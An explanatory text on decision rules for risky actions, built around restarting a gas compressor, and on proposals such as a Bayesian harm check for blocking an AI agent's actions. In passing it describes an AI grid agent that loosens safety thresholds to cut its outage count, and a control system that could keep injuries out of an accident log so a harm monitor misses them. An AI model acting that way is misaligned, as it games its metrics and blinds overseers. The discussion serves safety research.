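The record supports the second reading for rankings and for finding weak points, and the first for totals. When a team compares a purged restart with an unpurged one, many of its errors affect both estimates and partly cancel, which doesn't happen when it compares a total with a fixed limit. If the compressor's expected loss of 2,242 dollars is off by a factor of ten, the correct figure is about 22,000 or 220 dollars. If that difference would change the decision, the team can't decide from the estimate alone. The NRC combines the probabilities with engineering judgement.

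### When a probability may be too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction shouldn't influence public policy at all. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people, for instance by stopping companies from publishing AI models, owes them a justification, and an estimate with no visible basis doesn't provide one. Several readers replied that a government that doesn't act also exposes people to a risk they haven't accepted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the danger needs support too.

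Sufficiently similar past cases or a trusted theory could justify a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such cases for extinction by AI. They argue that past animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids of a size nobody has ever seen hit the Earth, because they can use data on thousands of small impacts and some physics to work out how frequency falls with size. No such theory exists for the development and control of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree, so their argument about past cases weakens gradually as a danger becomes more familiar.

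The remaining option is personal judgement, on which forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, and experienced forecasters gave 0.38%. A high estimate among the experts was at least 100 times a low one among the forecasters. The size of this disagreement isn't decisive by itself, because the ammonia teams disagreed as much about a truck. It matters more that the organisers of the ammonia exercise could find out why the teams disagreed about the pipe and reduce the gap from a factor of 20,000 to a factor of 6, while months of paid argument in the tournament changed few minds.

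Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that an evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing the first forecaster score better. But they assume that the two forecast different events, so luck in which events each one gets affects the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, about 100,000 forecasts are enough with either score, or about 1,000 if the evaluator uses only events with a probability below 1%. An evaluator can therefore detect exaggerated estimates of small risks when there are many rare events to forecast. The argument still holds for extinction, because nobody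 could score a forecast of it that came true.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and because scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to choose the upper end of a range. If the event happens, a forecaster who said zero is penalized far more than one who said 1%. The first point is plausible, though people who think AI is dangerous may also refuse to build it, which would bias selection the other way. The second is partly a misunderstanding. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of their distribution, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note. The mean is usually higher than the median, but it is the figure needed to calculate an expected loss.

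They advise governments to prefer policies that help across the whole range of estimates. A doctoral researcher whom Gary Marcus quotes in his newsletter instead asks how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. If every reasonable estimate falls on the same side of that threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The objection still applies when estimates fall on both sides, as they may for costly restrictions on AI.

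Little of this applies to restarting a compressor. The plant has similar machines to learn from, a theory of how gas burns, and precursors that can show within months whether the control system's early figures are any good. The plant's owner is a private decision maker, although the technician who bears the risk can fairly demand the same kind of explanation that a citizen can demand from a government. The argument does apply to the part of the estimate that covers unlisted risks, which has no theory or record behind it. It would apply almost in full if an AI system proposed to release a program that copies itself across the internet, because nobody could put an upper limit on the damage and few past cases would be similar.

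## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The control system also needs a rule for choosing an action based on its estimate of harm. It can restart the compressor at once, purge it first, or leave it off while gathering more information. Suppose purging costs 1,500 dollars in nitrogen and lost production and cuts the probability of a flammable mixture to a tenth of its original value. Every loss in the chain begins with a flammable mixture, so purging cuts every expected loss by the same proportion. These figures, like the rest of the example, are illustrative.

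### The lowest expected loss

The simplest rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss, including the cost of precautions.

| Version of the estimate | Restart ($) | Purge first ($) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 1,578 | 1,658 | Restart |
| With the ventilation fault | 2,242 | 1,724 | Purge |
| Independent steps, inputs treated as medians | 2,465 | 1,746 | Purge |

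The last row treats the probabilities of a mixture and of ignition as medians, each independently uncertain by a factor of 3. The means are higher than the medians, which raises the expected loss of restarting by 56%.

Purging is cheaper when the expected loss of restarting exceeds 1,500 / 0.9, or about 1,667 dollars. A 6% error in the first estimate would therefore reverse the choice, and nothing in this chain is known that accurately. Calculating this break-even figure first is useful because it shows how accurate the estimate has to be.

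The rule assumes that the probabilities are about right, that the costs include everything that matters, and that losing two million dollars is exactly twice as bad as losing one million. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a hypothetical case where the list of costs is incomplete. An AI agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

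### A cap on the probability of a harm

A cap, which engineers call a chance constraint, forbids any action whose probability of causing a named harm is above a limit. Suppose the plant's owner sets the limit at one death in 100,000 restarts, or 0.00001. An unpurged restart exceeds the limit in all three versions (0.000012, 0.0000455 and 0.000019), and a purged restart stays within it in all three. The cap therefore settles the choice without anyone putting a price on a life. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a similar limit on the probability of losing the crew of a space mission.

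A cap treats all harms beyond the line as equally bad. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) shows how this can go wrong. One way of controlling a robot leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Another leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. If the robot compares the smallest loss that each has at most a 30% chance of exceeding, the second looks better, at 1.99 against 2.

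A cap also does not account for the action's purpose. It would forbid an unpurged restart even if the compressor supplied a hospital in winter and there was no time to purge.

### A penalty on the tail

To take the size of the worst losses into account, the system can minimise

expected loss + w × conditional value at risk

where w determines how much the worst cases count. With independent steps, the average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 restarts is about 1,478,000 dollars without a purge and 159,000 with one. Purging is then the better choice for any w above about 0.00006.

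Some penalties lead to absurd choices. One that is popular in robotics adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations, where the first costs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the second costs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more, so its mean plus variance is higher (3.75 against 3.44) and a robot using this penalty would choose the second. Conditional value at risk avoids this mistake.

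Judging a plan by its average loss in the worst cases can still give contradictory answers as the plan unfolds. Suppose an owner accepts a plan only if the average loss in the worst half of cases is at most 5,000 dollars. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whether the owner faces a certain loss of 5,000 dollars or a one in four chance of losing 10,000. Both outcomes of the toss meet the limit exactly. Before the toss, however, the average for the worst half is 6,250 dollars, so the owner rejects a plan that would be acceptable whichever way the coin landed. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, which removes the contradiction but gives a figure that is harder to interpret.

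### The best worst case over a set of probabilities

If nobody trusts a single set of probabilities, the system can judge each action by its highest expected loss over several sets, as Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed for bets. Suppose a mixture and ignition may each be three times as likely as estimated, and the steps are otherwise independent. The highest expected loss is then 14,200 dollars for restarting and 2,920 dollars for purging, so purging is better by this rule.

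This rule is closely related to the tail penalty, because the average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 cases equals the highest expected loss under any set of probabilities that makes no outcome more than 1,000 times as likely as originally estimated.

The rule assumes that someone can say which probabilities are reasonable. If the set includes every conceivable probability, only the worst outcome matters. That outcome is a fatal explosion whether or not the system purges, so purging looks 1,500 dollars worse. Leaving the compressor off might then look best, just as a car whose only goal was never to crash would, in Majumdar and Pavone's example, never leave the garage.

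These rules can be combined. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) accept an AI agent's deployment only if it meets a tail limit for each kind of harm and a cap on the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. For the compressor, a reasonable combination is to exclude actions that exceed the cap on deaths, then choose the remaining action with the lowest expected loss.

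### What a gas test is worth

The system can also test for gas before choosing. With the ventilation fault in the model, the better of the two actions is to purge, at 1,724 dollars. Now suppose a perfect test could show whether there is a flammable mixture. In 98% of cases there is none, and the system can restart without any loss from this hazard. In the other 2%, an unpurged restart would have an expected loss of 2,242 / 0.02 = 112,100 dollars, so the system purges, at 1,500 + 11,210 = 12,710 dollars. Before the test, the expected cost of this plan is

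0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 12,710 = about 254 dollars

The test is therefore worth up to $1,724 − $254 = $1,470, which is the cost of a purge multiplied by the 98% chance that it is unnecessary. A reading from a portable detector costs far less, so a gas test should come before either action.

Real tests are less informative. In the earlier example, the gas reading was high before one restart in ten, and the probability of a mixture was 0.155 at a high reading and 0.005 at a low one. If mixtures are equally dangerous at both readings, a system that purges only at high readings has an expected cost of about 828 dollars, so the gauge is worth about 896 dollars. But the gauge isn't accurate enough to satisfy the cap, because even at a low reading, the probability that an unpurged restart kills someone is about 0.000011.

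A test is valuable only because it can change a decision. On average, the gas test doesn't change the expected loss of an unpurged restart, which stays at 2,242 dollars. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI agent would never test anything if it valued tests by how much they reduced the expected loss of a fixed action. The value of one test also depends on the others. Checking the fan is worth about 1,200 dollars without a gas test, but nothing for this decision after a perfect gas test, because the system would then make the same choice whatever the fan's condition.

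Higher stakes do not always justify more testing. Suppose the alternative to restarting is to leave the compressor off, which costs $1,500 and removes the danger. If a mixture would cost less than $1,500 / 0.155, or about $9,700, restarting is better even at a high reading. If it would cost more than $1,500 / 0.005, or $300,000, leaving the compressor off is better even at a low reading. Checking the gauge can change the decision only if the cost of a mixture falls between these two figures. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for a test that is equally reliable in both directions. An agent should go ahead without testing when the stakes are low, test when they are intermediate, and decline without testing when they are high.

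The researchers built a checker on this principle for AI agents that rely on stored facts, such as a delivery address that may be out of date. In one simulated environment, agents that always went ahead took a harmful action in 67% of cases. Agents with the checker took none by the same measure, and they spent 34% less on tests than agents with a fixed testing policy and the same information. But the checker allowed an action in only 44% of cases, and 7% of all runs still caused harm, counting errors in the original plan. In a second environment the checker was less effective, reducing harmful actions from 19% to 8%.

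Some tests are useful only in combination. At one setting, a checker that judged the value of each test separately let through 17% of the safe actions. Looking two tests ahead raised this to 100%.

### When to ask and when to wait

A system should test when the result could change its choice and the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of testing, including any delay. It should ask a person who may know something it can't measure, or who has the authority to settle a question it can't, such as whether the technician accepts the risk. It should wait if more information will become available or the danger will decrease, and if the benefit of waiting outweighs the harm from the delay.

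The system should also ask when every available action exceeds a limit. Suppose a perfect test finds gas. Even after a purge, the probability of a death is 0.00023, about 23 times the cap. Before the test, the plan to test and then purge met the cap because gas is rarely present, but anyone near the compressor now faces the higher risk. The system should leave the machine off and call someone. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes an untested design for managing AI agents that makes this a general requirement. The design applies hard limits before it ranks the options. If no option remains, it can ask for clarification, seek a person's approval for an exception, or stop, but it may not treat the limit as one more factor to weigh.

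Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, treat asking as one of six responses, alongside acting, checking, trying the action in an isolated copy of the system, clarifying the request and declining. Their system chooses the response with the lowest total of

remaining probability of error × cost of the error + cost of computing + cost of interrupting someone

Zhang and colleagues simulated runs of 20 actions and held the amount of computation constant. When the system could only check an action or let it through, 15.5% of runs contained a seriously harmful error. When it could also try reversible actions in isolation and send irreversible ones to a person, the figure fell to 7.0%. A simpler rule, which gave the strongest available scrutiny to the actions with the highest expected harm, brought it down to 5.8% but needed 45% more human approvals. The researchers assumed how effective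 each response would be instead of measuring it. Their assumption that human approval removes 96% of errors seems optimistic for an operator who has dozens of requests to approve every hour.

Waiting also costs money. If lost production costs 300 dollars an hour, waiting five hours for an answer costs as much as a purge. Waiting can also be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of pauses in AI development, distinguishes the hazard of taking further steps, which stops during a pause, from the hazard of the present state, which continues. Similarly, leaving the compressor off avoids the danger of restarting it, but gas can still seep out. An hour's wait may clear the air if the fan works but let a gas mixture build up if it doesn't, so the system should check the fan before deciding to wait. An aircraft in flight may have no safe way to wait. A system that asks for help needs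 a safe state to stay in and a plan in case nobody answers.

### The same action every day

A probability that seems small for one restart may not be small for a year of them. If each restart has the same probability p of an explosion, independently of the others, the probability of at least one explosion in n restarts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0006 and one unpurged restart a day, the chance of at least one explosion in a year is about 20%. Multiplying 365 by 0.0006 gives 22%, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with two explosions twice.

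The probability P grows at most in proportion to the number of steps n, because doubling n multiplies P by 2 − P, which is always less than 2. Two years of restarts therefore give about 35%, not the 40% that proportional growth would give. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula but wrongly write that doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly" when the risk per step is small.

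The chance of at least one explosion in n restarts is at most n × p, even if the restarts are dependent, as long as each has the same overall probability p. Suppose the fan is either broken all year, with probability 0.01, or working all year. The probability of an explosion on any given day is still 0.0006, but the chance of at least one in the year is only about 5%. Most of the risk comes from the rare plant with a broken fan, where an explosion is almost certain.

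Risk can grow more than proportionally if p rises, for example because a machine wears out or an earlier mistake makes the next one more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for an older coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measured ten AI models, whose average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on the longest. For most models, the early part of the fall was steeper than a constant error rate would predict. The paper attributes this to errors that persist from one step to the next. If a single error is enough to fail a task, that can't be the whole explanation, because errors clustered in a few runs leave more of the other runs error-free. The steps in longer tasks may have been harder.

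### Risk budgets for a whole plan

A cap on each action doesn't limit the total. If every daily restart just met the cap of 0.00001, the chance of a death over the year would be about 0.4%. A planner can instead set a risk budget Δ for the whole plan and divide it among the parts, so that

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N ≤ Δ

where δᵢ is the highest probability of failure allowed in part i. This works because the probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, a result called Boole's inequality.

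Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, use this method to plan routes for vehicles. Their example is a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. A driver who keeps well away from the wall on the straights, where going close saves no time, can use most of this risk budget at the corner, where going close does save time. This is better than keeping the same distance from the wall everywhere. A gas plant could similarly save its risk budget for the days when a delay would do the most damage.

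Adding the probabilities is slightly too cautious when failures are independent, because a budget of 1% then allows a true risk of just over 0.99%. It is far too cautious when all the parts fail together, because a plan with 100 equal parts then has a true risk of only 0.01%. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) adds a different kind of caution by requiring a route to stay within its budget under the worst of a set of probability distributions. For systems that run indefinitely, *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) sets a limit made up of a fixed amount plus an allowance that grows with time, such as a further amount for each million steps.

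A badly managed harm budget can make serious errors more common. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated agents a fixed budget of expected harm for each run. When an action would exceed it, the system had to choose a safer response. With the same amount of computation, this raised the share of runs with a serious error from 7.0% to 11.8%. The agents used up the budget early and then used their checks on later actions that carried little risk. The racing driver avoids this by looking at the whole course before deciding where to take risks. An AI system that doesn't know what it will have to do later can't plan so well, but it can keep part of the budget in reserve and change how it divides the budget as it learns more. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts its division of risk in this way while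 it is running.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A risk budget still needs a limit on total risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court decision, this means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

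The British test differs from minimising expected loss, which rejects a precaution that costs even slightly more than it saves. A purge costs 1,500 dollars and, if the steps are independent, avoids about 1,420 dollars of expected loss. The difference of about 80 dollars is hardly a gross disproportion, so the British test would require the purge in every version of the estimate. The test's weakness is that "gross" has no agreed numerical threshold, so an AI system would need someone to set one.

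Daily restarts exceed the yearly limit for workers if the same technician is always the one exposed, which the comparison of single restarts did not show. With the ventilation fault included, daily unpurged restarts have about a 1.6% chance of killing someone in a year, 16 times the limit. Purged restarts also exceed it, at about 0.17%. The best option is to lock the enclosure during every restart, even when the fan alarm sounds, but the decision rule could not select it because it ranks only the options it is given. In the model, locking the enclosure prevents all injuries and reduces the expected loss of an unpurged restart to 1,340 dollars. This is below the break-even figure of 1,667 dollars, so the purge is no longer worth its cost.

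### Objections to expected loss

One objection to using expected loss is that it can favor bets that lead to ruin when repeated. Suppose a bet doubles an owner's wealth with a probability of 60% and otherwise takes all of it. Each bet raises the average wealth by 20%, but an owner who bets everything ten times in a row has only a 0.6% chance of having anything left. Defenders of expected loss reply that the owner should weight each loss by how much it matters instead of counting dollars. Ruin then gets a very high weight, and the bet looks bad. This answers the objection for an owner who bears the whole loss. But an owner with 10 million dollars can't pay for a 15 million dollar accident, so the owner's calculation leaves out the 5 million dollars that falls on other people.

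Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of money the owner holds in reserve helps against irreversible harm, and that only prevention works. They also conclude that human review doesn't work, but this follows from their assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. A person who has to approve the restart beforehand can stop it.

Another objection is that a tiny probability of vast harm can dominate the expected loss. If someone claims that a restart has a one in a trillion chance of causing 10 quadrillion dollars of damage, that adds 10,000 dollars to the expected loss, far more than everything else in the assessment, and a larger imagined disaster would add more. One reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But people can then divide a serious risk into many small ones and ignore them all, and a risk too small to count once may matter over a million repetitions.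 Another reply is to limit how bad any outcome can count as being, but it's hard to justify treating the deaths of ten billion people as no worse than the deaths of one billion.

A better first response is to ask for the evidence and consider whether the alternatives could also cause the vast disaster. If nothing suggests that restarting is more likely to cause it than purging, it adds the same expected harm to both options and doesn't affect the choice. This doesn't help when some evidence suggests that one option is more dangerous, and philosophers still disagree about what to do then.

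The remaining objection is that a single total allows the owner's gain to outweigh the technician's danger. A common reply is to limit the risk to each individual first, then minimise expected loss within those limits. Letting everyone veto any risk to themselves would go too far, because nobody could then drive a truck past a pedestrian. Many such risks are fair because the people exposed to them also benefit when others are free to impose them. The technician gets no comparable benefit from an unpurged restart, so a low probability of death doesn't make it fair for the control system to go ahead without asking.

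## Using a harm estimate to block an AI system's actions

So far the control system has both proposed the restart and estimated its danger, but two separate components can do these jobs. A planner proposes actions. A harm check estimates the probability that each action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Developers can't test an AI system in every situation it might meet, but a harm check only has to assess the action that the planner is proposing now.

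A harm estimate from a single model of the world is only as reliable as that model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes keeping many theories of the world and weighting each by how well the evidence supports it. A safety check then rejects an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm.

The proposal belongs to a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. Such a system has three parts: a world model that predicts what actions will do, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action violates the specification. In the gas plant, the event tree is a simple world model, and the cap of one death in 100,000 restarts is a specification. The verifier compares the tree's estimate with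 the cap. The programme aims for a quantitative guarantee, even if only a probabilistic one, because a test that finds no bad behaviour doesn't guarantee safety. No one yet knows whether this is possible for a powerful general-purpose system.

### Keeping every plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people who each hold a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outnumbered. They can avoid underestimating the harm by adopting the highest estimate that any member gives.

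Real theories don't all fit the evidence equally well, so the check ignores those that have become implausible. By Bayes' theorem, a theory's weight is proportional to its weight before the evidence (its prior weight) times the probability it gave to that evidence. The check ranks the theories from heaviest to lightest and keeps a theory if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all heavier theories)

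where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A smaller α keeps more theories.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability of harm from an action is 0.01, 0.05 and 0.4 under them, respectively. The weighted average is 0.006 + 0.015 + 0.04 = 0.061. The check compares α with each theory's share of the combined weight of that theory and those ranked above it. This share is 0.3/0.9, or a third, for the second theory and 0.1 for the third. With α = 0.2, the check keeps the first two theories and uses the higher of their probabilities, 0.05. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three and uses 0.4.

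At α = 0.2, the cautious figure is lower than the plain average because the check has discarded the third theory, which supplies 0.04 of the average's 0.061. If the threshold were 0.055, the cautious check would allow an action that a check using the average would block. Designers can avoid this by using the higher of the two figures. This doesn't weaken any guarantee, because an upper bound is still an upper bound after it is raised.

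The method resembles judging an action by its highest expected loss over a set of probabilities, except that the evidence and α determine the set. It also partly solves the satellite problem, in which worse data lowered the estimate. With less evidence, more theories usually remain plausible, and adding a theory to the set can raise the highest figure but not lower it.

### When the bound holds

The mathematics is simplest when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The check can then use the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm. In the example, this is the third theory, with a product of 0.04. Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there are enough observations, the probability of harm predicted by that theory is at least as high as the true probability. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and an agent's observations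 are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

Their main result drops the assumption of independence. Let H be harm, x the situation and the proposed action, D the data so far, τ* the true theory and P(τ*) its prior weight. The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × P(τ*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every proposed action:

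P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories τ that the check keeps

The proof relies on a limit to how far evidence can mislead. Misleading evidence may lower the true theory's weight for a while, but 1 divided by that weight never rises on average. Such a quantity has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the true theory's weight has at most a one in 20 chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior weight. If α is smaller than a twentieth of the prior weight, then outside that one in 20 chance the check always keeps the true theory, and the highest figure it finds is at least as high as the true one.

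If each of the three theories started with a prior weight of 1/3, the theorem would guarantee the following:

| α | Theories kept | Bound on harm | Guaranteed chance that the bound always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | First | 0.01 | None |
| 0.2 | First and second | 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.05 | All three | 0.4 | 85% |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.4 | 97% |

Even with three theories, α has to be below about 0.017 for 95% confidence. A realistic world model would contain far more theories, each with a tiny prior weight, and nobody would know the weight of the true one. If the prior halves a theory's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and α has to be even smaller.

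A true theory with zero prior weight stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, both wrong. Suppose one gives heads a probability of 70% and the other 30%. When heads are ten ahead, the observer favours the first theory by about 4,800 to 1. If the tosses continue, tails will eventually be ten ahead, and the observer will be just as sure of the second. The observer will keep switching between the two for as long as the tosses go on. A harm check has the same problem with an unlisted risk, because none of its theories includes the cause of the accident.

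### Too much caution

A very small α helps keep the true theory but also keeps many false ones. Evidence removes some of them quickly. If the action in the example were harmless ten times in a row, the third theory's weight would fall from 0.1 to about 0.0008, and the bound at α = 0.05 would drop from 0.4 to 0.05. But to collect that evidence, the check would have to allow an action that may have a 40% chance of causing harm. If it blocks the action, the evidence has to come from other plants, physical models or safer tests.

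A false theory can agree with every record of past restarts, however many there are, and still predict that the next new kind of restart will cause an explosion. Until someone tries that restart, the records can't rule the theory out, and if the theory is simple enough to have a reasonable prior weight, the check will block the restart. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. That would help with tasks people already do safely, but much less with actions nobody has tried, which most need checking.

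### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a small simulated "bandit", a slot machine with several arms that pay different amounts. It had ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features were valuable, and an arm's average reward was the number of valuable features it had. Actual rewards varied randomly around that average. The agent knew the arms' features but not the hidden list, so every reward gave it information about all the arms.

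If a reward exceeded a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended, which the researchers counted as a death. They set the limit at the average reward they expected from the best arm. The most profitable arms were therefore the most dangerous, and pulling an arm whose average was exactly at the limit caused an explosion half the time. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended early if the check rejected every arm.

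The researchers compared four checks over 10,000 episodes, with several values of the threshold for rejecting an arm:

| Check | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" check | The true probability, which a real check wouldn't know | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Average | The weighted average over all theories | No deaths at low thresholds, frequent deaths at higher ones; generally less reward than the cheating check |
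| Plausible theories | The highest figure among the theories kept by α | From very few deaths and little reward (α near 0) to frequent deaths (α near 1) |
| Independent-data rule | The figure from the theory with the largest weight times harm | Few deaths and little reward, like a low α |

Because the cheating check's estimates were perfect, the deaths under it came from its threshold. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying, so even a check with perfect estimates needs a risk budget that limits the total risk across steps.

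The results of the check based on plausible theories depended heavily on α. When α was near 0, the check rejected almost every action, even at the higher thresholds. Raising α let the agent earn more reward, but at a threshold of 0.1 the reward eventually fell because early deaths cut too many episodes short. At intermediate values of α, the check performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

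These results give little reason to prefer the more complicated check to the average. The hidden list had 1,024 possible versions, so each theory had a prior weight of 1/1,024, and 95% confidence required α to be below about 0.00005. For any α above 1/1,024, the theorem guaranteed nothing. In a separate test where the agent chose arms at random, the estimates at larger values of α were above the true probability far more often than the theorem guaranteed, mostly because they overestimated the danger of fairly safe arms. For arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, and a developer who reported only how often the bound held would have missed this.

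The bandit was also an unusually easy test because the true theory was certain to be on the list, the computer could calculate every weight, and an explosion was clearly harmful.

### Saying what harm means

Outside the slot-machine example, someone has to define what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues require only that harm be a yes-or-no event, so the check could use any of the definitions that compare an outcome with a baseline. It could also run separately for deaths and injuries, with a different threshold for each, which would preserve some of the information that a single yes-or-no event discards.

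Developers can't label enough examples by hand to cover everything people mean by "harm". The proposed solution is to write the rule in ordinary language and treat each reasonable interpretation of it as part of a theory. If the rule is "no worker may be injured", one interpretation might count temporary ringing in the ears as an injury and another might not. The check can then block an action that is harmful under any plausible interpretation. This avoids committing to the wrong meaning too early, but it makes the check more cautious, because every ambiguity gives an action another way to fail.

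A subtler ambiguity is between harm that occurs and harm that someone records. Suppose a control system learns about injuries from the plant's accident log. One theory predicts injuries, and another predicts log entries. While the log is accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. If the system finds a way to keep injuries out of the log, the second theory predicts no harm. After the tampering, the data would favour that theory, because it correctly predicts what the log will contain.

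Here a small α has an advantage over the average, because the check is then very likely to keep both theories for as long as the log is accurate. If the first theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the check can block the first attempt, while an average might give that theory too little weight to block it. This works only if someone has included tampering in the definition of harm.

### Replacing exact weights with a trained predictor

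A computer can calculate exact weights for 1,024 theories, but not for every theory of how a gas plant or a city works. Finding the plausible theory that predicts the most harm is harder still, and the check must repeat this search for each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights in advance, so that each answer is fast. They also suggest working with partial theories, much as a person considering a risky step imagines a few ways it could go wrong without modelling the whole world. The published bounds don't yet cover either shortcut.

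The network would be part of a larger design called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI as a system trained to explain observations and answer questions, with no goals of its own in the world. One proposed use is to estimate the harm that a separate AI agent's planned actions could cause.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways limited computing power could make the estimates inaccurate. In the first, the network may get the details of a good theory slightly wrong. Developers can estimate the size of such errors and lower the threshold to match. For example, if an estimate could be too low by a factor of 3, a limit of 1% should become about 0.33%.

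The network may also miss a good theory. The 2025 paper compares the search to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, which measures height just where the searcher is standing. Giving the network every theory that human scientists have proposed would at least keep it from missing known ones. Tightening the threshold would help much less, because if the network has never found the dangerous theory, its uncertainty estimate may also be low.

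### Comparing an action with doing nothing

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further, with a predictor that learns from statements marked either as direct observations or as claims somebody made. From "a website stated that the pump is safe", the predictor can learn that the website made the claim without having to treat the claim as true. The paper sets out what this labelling must achieve but leaves the algorithm for later work.

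The new check compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output, p₁, with the probability if it withholds the output, p₀. The output may be an answer to a question or a proposed action. The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

rise = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

A fall counts as zero, and the system withholds the output if the rise reaches a set limit.

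If releasing an output raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002, the log-odds rise by 0.69. If it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.18, they rise by 0.68. The check treats these increases as nearly equal because both roughly double the odds. But the first adds one case of harm per 1,000 outputs and the second adds 80. If the harm is a death valued at 13 million dollars, the added expected loss per output is 13,000 dollars in the first case and 1.04 million in the second.

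Log-odds are useful for rare disasters. If an action raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, the probability increases by less than 0.001, but the log-odds rise by 6.9. Log-odds are less useful when the danger is already high, because an action can then add a lot to the probability of harm without raising the log-odds much. A system could cover both cases by also limiting the absolute increase in probability.

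The comparison also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs a separate analysis where doing nothing carries risk, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. Suppose a hospital's patients face a 10% risk of serious harm if a compressor stays off in winter, and a 12% risk if it is restarted in an emergency. Restarting raises the log-odds of harm by only 0.2, so the comparison may allow it even though both options are dangerous. With a threshold of 1%, the 2024 check, like any fixed cap, would reject the restart. If it assesses only proposed actions, it would never assess the risk of leaving the compressor off. In the bandit experiment, rejecting every arm ended the episode harmlessly, so the experiment couldn't reveal this problem.

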